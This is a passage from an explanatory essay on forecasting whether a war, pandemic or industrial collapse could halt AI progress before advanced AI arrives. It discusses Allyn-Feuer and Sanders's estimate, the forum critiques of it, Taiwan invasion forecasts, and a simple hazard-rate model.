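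Fabs would depend on AI, which would in turn depend on them for new chips. A long blackout or network failure could stop both at once. Engineers would then have to restart the fabs without AI, or first find enough working chips and electricity to run it. E. M. Forster described a more extreme version in his 1909 story *The Machine Stops*, in which people depend on a machine that nobody can repair any longer.

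The danger is greatest if the AI runs only in distant data centres. A fab with its own servers, generator and copy of the model could keep using the AI after an outage elsewhere. An AI-run fab would probably also leave better records than a human-run one, since the system could log every adjustment and the reason for it. But those records would help only people with enough practice to use them. Companies could preserve that practice by having engineers regularly run part of the fab without AI, although this would reduce output and companies might be tempted to stop if nothing had gone wrong for years.

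## How likely a lasting halt is, and whether advanced AI would come first

An industrial collapse could stop AI for decades, but only if it happened while AI still depended on the industry that collapsed. Forecasters have published many estimates of when advanced AI will arrive, and some of how likely particular disasters are, such as a war over Taiwan. Very few have tried to estimate the chance that a disaster would come first.

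### An estimate from 2023

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders made the fullest attempt at an estimate in June 2023, as part of a wider forecast of whether AI would be able to do nearly all human work, at human cost or less, by 2043. They listed ten conditions for this and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones held. The first five were technical: suitable algorithms (60%), a way for AI to learn faster than people do (40%), running costs below $25 per hour of human-equivalent work (16%), cheap and capable robots (60%), and enough chips and power (46%). Multiplying these gives about 1%. The other five were that nothing would derail development in the meantime, and including them lowered the estimate to 0.4%.

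Two of those five concern regulation (a 70% chance of avoiding derailment) and delays that AI itself causes (90%). The other three cover the shocks that could break the industry:

| Shock | Chance that it doesn't delay AI past 2043 | Past 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| War | 70% | 90% |
| Pandemic | 90% | 95% |
| Severe depression | 95% | 98% |
| All three | 60% | 84% |

By their figures, there is a 40% chance that at least one of these shocks pushes AI past 2043. This is much higher than the chance of a collapse because it includes short delays. A war that delayed AI from 2041 to 2046 would count, for example. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected the loss of TSMC to delay AI by a handful of years. They also thought that if AI came by 2043, it would probably come near the end of the period, so a delay of a few years could easily push it past that date.

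The chance of a delay is only 16% for 2100. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that over this timescale, a shock matters only if it causes a lasting inability to build AI. This makes the 16% a much better guide to the risk of a lasting halt, although it would still include a delay from 2095 to 2105.

They also advise anyone who expects AI soon to use lower figures, because a war that delays AI by five years would not push it past the 2043 deadline if it would otherwise have arrived in 2033.

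### Objections to multiplying the steps

Readers criticised the forecast at length in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. One suspected a "multiple-stage fallacy", the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for dividing an outcome into so many steps that the product of their probabilities is bound to be tiny. People who do this tend to overlook other routes to the same outcome. Another reader thought Yudkowsky had declared it a fallacy too early, based on two examples. Businesses use the same method to predict how many potential customers will get through every stage of a sale, and it works fairly well.

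The AI researcher Paul Christiano objected more specifically to another part of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*. A war or a chip shortage makes AI harder to build rather than impossible, so he thought forecasters should add up such difficulties instead of multiplying probabilities. Suppose a project succeeds if the sum of five quantities is above average, and each quantity is equally likely to be above or below its own average. The project has a 50% chance of success. Requiring all five to be above average would put the chance at 1/2⁵, or about 3%.

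Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that they had estimated the odds of a delay past 2043, not the odds of a war, and that most wars, pandemics and depressions wouldn't cause one. Christiano concluded that their 70% was a correction to a forecast that had ignored war, and that it would make sense to also list things that could speed AI up. His objection is stronger against the technical steps than against the three shocks, because better algorithms can make up for expensive chips, but avoiding a pandemic doesn't repair a bombed fab.

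Another reader pointed out that the 30% chance of derailment by war was inconsistent with the technical steps. Those steps assume that companies have massively expanded chip production, which would probably make the world less dependent on Taiwan. The reader thought 30% was reasonable only if production stayed concentrated there. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders called this a great criticism and accepted that their figure might be too high.

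The same reader suggested counting events that could unexpectedly speed AI up, such as an economic boom. Three such events, each with a 5% chance of bringing AI before 2043, would raise the overall forecast from 0.4% to about 14% (1 − 0.95³). With a 1% chance each, they would raise it to about 3%. The reader conceded that it is easier to delay a project that is barely on schedule than to rescue one that is decades behind. War could sometimes speed AI up too. Another reader, whom Allyn-Feuer and Sanders asked for a figure, guessed that an invasion of Taiwan had a 20% chance of making AI by 2043 more likely, and a higher chance if the invasion began by about 2030.

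One reader also disagreed with Allyn-Feuer and Sanders about depressions. The reader thought perhaps one financial crisis in ten would seriously derail AI, and took them to mean something like one in two. The reader saw no slowdown in research papers, patents or the size of AI models after past crises. American patent applications did fall in the 1930s, but technology kept advancing.

These estimates all depend on how much computation advanced AI will need. In one reply, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders consider the possibility that training an early version would take 3 × 10³⁰ to 3 × 10³⁵ operations. The AI chips running at the end of 2025 would need about 15 years to perform the lower number and more than a million years to perform the higher one, so losing the fabs would probably prevent anyone from training such an AI. But if a training run 100 times larger than Grok 4's were enough, the same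 chips could complete it in about three months.

### Forecasts of a war over Taiwan

War is the largest risk in the 2023 estimate, and there are many newer forecasts of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?*, casens (2022) asks users of the forecasting site Metaculus for the chance of an invasion before 1 January of several years. Polymarket and Manifold are prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price is a rough estimate of its probability. In spring 2026, The Straits Times' *The chips chokehold that could end the AI investment boom* gave Polymarket's price for an invasion by the end of 2027, and TradingPedia's *Crude Falls as Iran Peace Hopes Grow, Taiwan in Focus* (2026) gave it again in June. Manifold's *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?*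 covers a longer period.

| Event | Forecast | Date of forecast | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invasion by the end of 2027 | Metaculus | July 2025 | 20% |
| | Metaculus | October 2025 | 15% |
| | Polymarket | Spring 2026 | 20% |
| | Polymarket | June 2026 | 15.5% |
| Invasion before 2030 | Metaculus | July 2025 | 30% |
| | Manifold | May 2026 | 32% |
| Invasion before 2035 | Metaculus | July 2025 | 41% |
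| Full-scale blockade before 2030 | Metaculus | October 2025 | 40% |
| Full-scale blockade before 2035 | Metaculus | October 2025 | 70% |

The forecasts agree quite well, partly because forecasters can see one another's numbers. The blockade figures come from only 86 people. A blockade is also the kind of conflict most likely to leave the fabs intact.

Manifold's market on a Chinese invasion of Taiwan follows a Metaculus question, which counts an invasion only if China deploys at least 1,000 military personnel to Taiwan with the aim of bringing the main island under its rule. A landing that failed within days could meet that definition without damaging any chip fabs.

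Polymarket's price for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan during 2026 fell from 13% in January, according to Asianet Newsable's *A New Crypto Wallet Is Wagering Big On A China–Taiwan Conflict* (2026), to 7% on 8 May, according to dnoticias.pt's *Possível invasão de Taiwan pela China ainda em 2026 move milhões* (2026). Much of this fall happened because less of the year was left. At a constant risk, a 13% chance at the start of January would have shrunk to about 9% by 8 May.

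American intelligence agencies see less risk of an invasion in the next year or so than the prediction markets imply. They conclude, in an assessment quoted in the Straits Times column, that China's leaders have no current plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and no fixed timetable for unification. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* also calls Manifold's 22% for an invasion by the end of 2027 a bit high, though its author claims no expertise on China.

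Individual officials and scholars have often sounded more certain. *Is a conflict over Taiwan drawing near?*, a review of such predictions, mentions that in 2022 an American admiral, Mike Gilday, said China might invade that year or the next. Robert O'Brien, a former US national security adviser, warned in 2021 and again in 2023 that China might invade within two years. China did not invade in any of these periods, though both men had said only that it was possible. The scholar Oriana Skylar Mastro went further in 2022, when she put the chance of some use of force within five years at 100%, a period that runs until 2027.

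An invasion is far more likely than a lasting halt. Metaculus's forecast of a 41% chance of invasion before 2035 implies a hazard rate of about 5.6% a year. If one invasion in twenty led to the loss of the chip industry for decades, the rate of such halts would be 0.28% a year. One in twenty is only a guess, but the true share is probably small, because the war would have to ruin the industry in several other countries as well.

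### Nuclear war and global catastrophe

For its 2024 report *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than ten million people by 2045. The median expert on nuclear weapons said 5%. The median among superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, was 1%. Not every nuclear war that deadly would cause a lasting halt, since one between India and Pakistan could kill that many people and leave the fabs undamaged.

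In an earlier FRI tournament, held in 2022, participants estimated the chance that a catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median was 20% among experts and 9% among superforecasters, equivalent to annual chances of 0.29% and 0.12%.

Such a catastrophe corresponds only roughly to a lasting halt. A pandemic could kill a tenth of humanity and still allow chipmaking to recover within a few years, whereas a war between the main chipmaking countries could do lasting harm with fewer deaths. The totals also include disasters that AI might cause, and an AI able to kill 800 million people would presumably already be very advanced. Still, the figures are close to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate for 2100, which is reassuring because the methods had little in common.

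### Which would come first

A simple model can combine these risks with forecasts of AI. Let c be the hazard rate of a lasting halt and a the hazard rate of advanced AI arriving, and suppose that both stay constant. The chance that neither has happened after t years is e^(−(a+c)t). Multiplying this by c and adding it up over all future time gives the chance that the halt comes first:

P(halt first) = ∫₀^∞ c e^(−(a+c)t) dt = c/(a + c)

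If the median arrival of advanced AI is m years away, its yearly rate of arrival is a = ln 2/m. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate a 40% chance of a delaying shock over 20 years, which gives a yearly rate of c = −ln(0.6)/20, or about 2.6%. With a median arrival in 5 years, a is 13.9% and the halt comes first in 16% of cases. With a median of 24 years, a is 2.9% and the halt comes first in 47% of cases.

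But 2.6% is an upper bound, since most of the shocks it includes would only delay AI. Their estimate of a 16% chance of a delay past 2100 gives a rate of about 0.23% a year, less than a tenth as high.

Forecasts of AI disagree at least as much. In July 2026 Metaculus forecasters expected the first "weakly general" AI in August 2028 and the first "general AI system" in October 2032. The second question is harder and requires the AI to assemble a physical model car from instructions. Some forecasters at AI Futures, the group behind *AI 2027*, put their median date for superintelligence in the 2030s, according to *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, though their models still gave it a substantial chance of arriving before 2030. In April 2026 the group estimated that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months.

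FRI's panel expects a much longer wait. In results FRI published in June 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If it does arrive by then, the median date is 2050 for the experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The panel counts an AI as AGI only if it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. FRI has warned that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

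The experts' two answers fit a constant rate well. An 80% chance over 74 years gives a = 2.2% a year, and at that rate half of the arrivals before 2100 would come by 2050. The median arrival is about 24 years away if AGI arrives this century, but about 32 years away when the experts' 20% chance that it doesn't is included.

This table shows how often the halt comes first:

| Basis for c | c per year | Median AI arrival in 5 years | 10 years | 24 years | 32 years |
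|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, delay past 2043 | 2.6% | 16% | 27% | 47% | 54% |
| Experts, global catastrophe by 2100 | 0.29% | 2% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, delay past 2100 | 0.23% | 2% | 3% | 7% | 10% |
| Superforecasters, global catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 1% | 2% | 4% | 5% |

The lower three rows are better guides to a halt that lasts for decades. In those rows, the chance that such a halt comes before advanced AI is 1–4% if advanced AI is at most ten years away, and 4–12% if it is 24 to 32 years away. Switching from FRI's AI forecast to Metaculus's changes the result about as much as switching between these estimates of c.

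If the experts took wars and other disasters into account in their AI forecast, the 54% in the top row is far too high for a halt that lasts beyond 2100. They gave a 20% chance that AGI won't arrive this century, and that 20% has to cover not only such halts but also technical failure, strict regulation and disagreement about whether some system counts as AGI.

### Rates that change

Neither rate is likely to stay constant. Metaculus's July 2025 forecasts imply that the risk of an invasion of Taiwan is about 9% a year until the end of 2027, 7% a year in 2028 and 2029, and 3% a year from 2030 to 2034. This is the danger forecasters know most about, and it is greatest in the next few years, before most of them expect advanced AI. The risk from the kind of population decline Hanson predicts would be greater later, because such a decline could hardly threaten the chip industry before the second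 half of the century.

The rate at which advanced AI might arrive, a, may be highest in the next few years, while training compute is growing several-fold a year. If the current approach fails to produce advanced AI, investment may fall, and a with it. If a is 10% a year for ten years and 2% a year afterwards, and the rate of a lasting halt, c, is 0.25% a year, the halt comes first in 5.6% of cases, compared with 2.4% if a stays at 10%. The median arrival of advanced AI is seven years away in both versions. A forecast's median therefore doesn't show how long AI might take if it is late, which affects the chance that a halt comes first.

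The model also treats a halt as the immediate end of AI progress, which is too pessimistic because researchers could keep improving their methods on the surviving chips. If the pre-halt arrival rate of advanced AI implied a median wait of five years, and that rate fell to a quarter of its old value for the ten years after the halt, advanced AI would still arrive within those ten years after 29% of halts.

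### Shocks and AI affect each other

The formula assumes that the two rates are independent, but a shock could change when advanced AI arrives without ending AI progress. Most AI forecasts leave this out. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that forecasters usually imagine a war over Taiwan as a fight about AI, even though China might attack for unrelated reasons. The post says that AI Futures's overall forecasts don't mention the possibility of such a conflict, and that forecasters should say so when they ignore it.

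Many AI forecasts would move later if they included a war, and a longer wait leaves more time for something worse to happen. If the annual risk of a lasting halt is 0.23%, five extra years add only about one percentage point to the total risk. If the war left the world so unstable that the annual risk rose to 2.6%, those five years would add about 12 points.

The approach of advanced AI could also cause a war, if a rival attacks a country that is close to building it. According to the same post, if American or Chinese leaders recognised the importance of AGI during a war that had started for other reasons, attacks on fabs and data centres, secret government projects and assassinations would probably follow. Enough mutual sabotage could, in the post's view, delay AGI significantly. If the approach of advanced AI multiplied c by five in the five years before it arrived, the chance of a lasting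 halt in those years would be 5.6% instead of about 1%.

### Whether advanced AI would still need people

Advanced AI would still run on chips that people make. FRI's definition covers only mainly non-physical occupations, so an AI could meet it and still need people to mine copper, repair coolant pumps and service lithography machines. Metaculus's harder question includes assembling a model car, but that is much simpler than maintaining a fab.

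In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that robots would be a serious obstacle because existing robot bodies couldn't do most human jobs, even if a human-level AI controlled them. Human bodies repair themselves, last for decades, use little energy and have excellent senses. As evidence, they point out that remotely operated robots are rare. Plenty of people around the world would control one for a dollar an hour, so companies could already save a lot of money this way if the robots were good enough.

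Christiano replied that a sufficiently powerful AI could manage with existing robot bodies, while an AI of roughly human ability would need cheap bodies resembling ours. He also expected AI to automate research first, which would speed up work on robots. The lack of remotely operated robots is good evidence about what a human mind can do with today's hardware, but weaker evidence about what an AI could do if it could design better hardware.

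They also disagreed about how fast AI could learn physical work. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders warned that it could be slow, as it had been for self-driving cars. Despite enormous investment, the cars had learned more slowly than teenagers, because simulations are imperfect and mistakes on real roads have serious consequences. Christiano answered that people learn to operate unfamiliar machines within tens of hours, and that thousands of copies of an AI could practise at the same time. He thought running 10,000 copies should cut the learning time at least tenfold. Practising in parallel works better for common jobs than for rare ones, because thousands of robots can practise changing a pump, but there are too few EUV machines for thousands to practise on.

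Even with suitable designs, the robots would take years to build. If factories made 100,000 capable robots in the first year and doubled their output annually, within five years they would have made enough to replace the chip industry's roughly two million workers. Replacing the workers in the wider economy that supports the chip industry would take longer. If Stross's lower estimate of 100 million people is right and half of them work, the factories would need nine years to make one robot for each worker. Better robots could each do several people's jobs, but they would also wear out, and making them would take chips, metals and electricity from other uses.

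An AI that could do all office work might therefore depend on human industry for another five to fifteen years. The chance of a lasting halt over ten years would be about 2% at a rate of 0.23% a year, or 23% at the upper bound of 2.6%, although most of the shocks behind the higher figure would be temporary setbacks. Advanced AI could reduce the risk by helping people develop vaccines, design simpler electrical transformers or find substitutes for scarce materials. It could also increase the risk if governments fought over it or companies stopped training the people they would need in an emergency.
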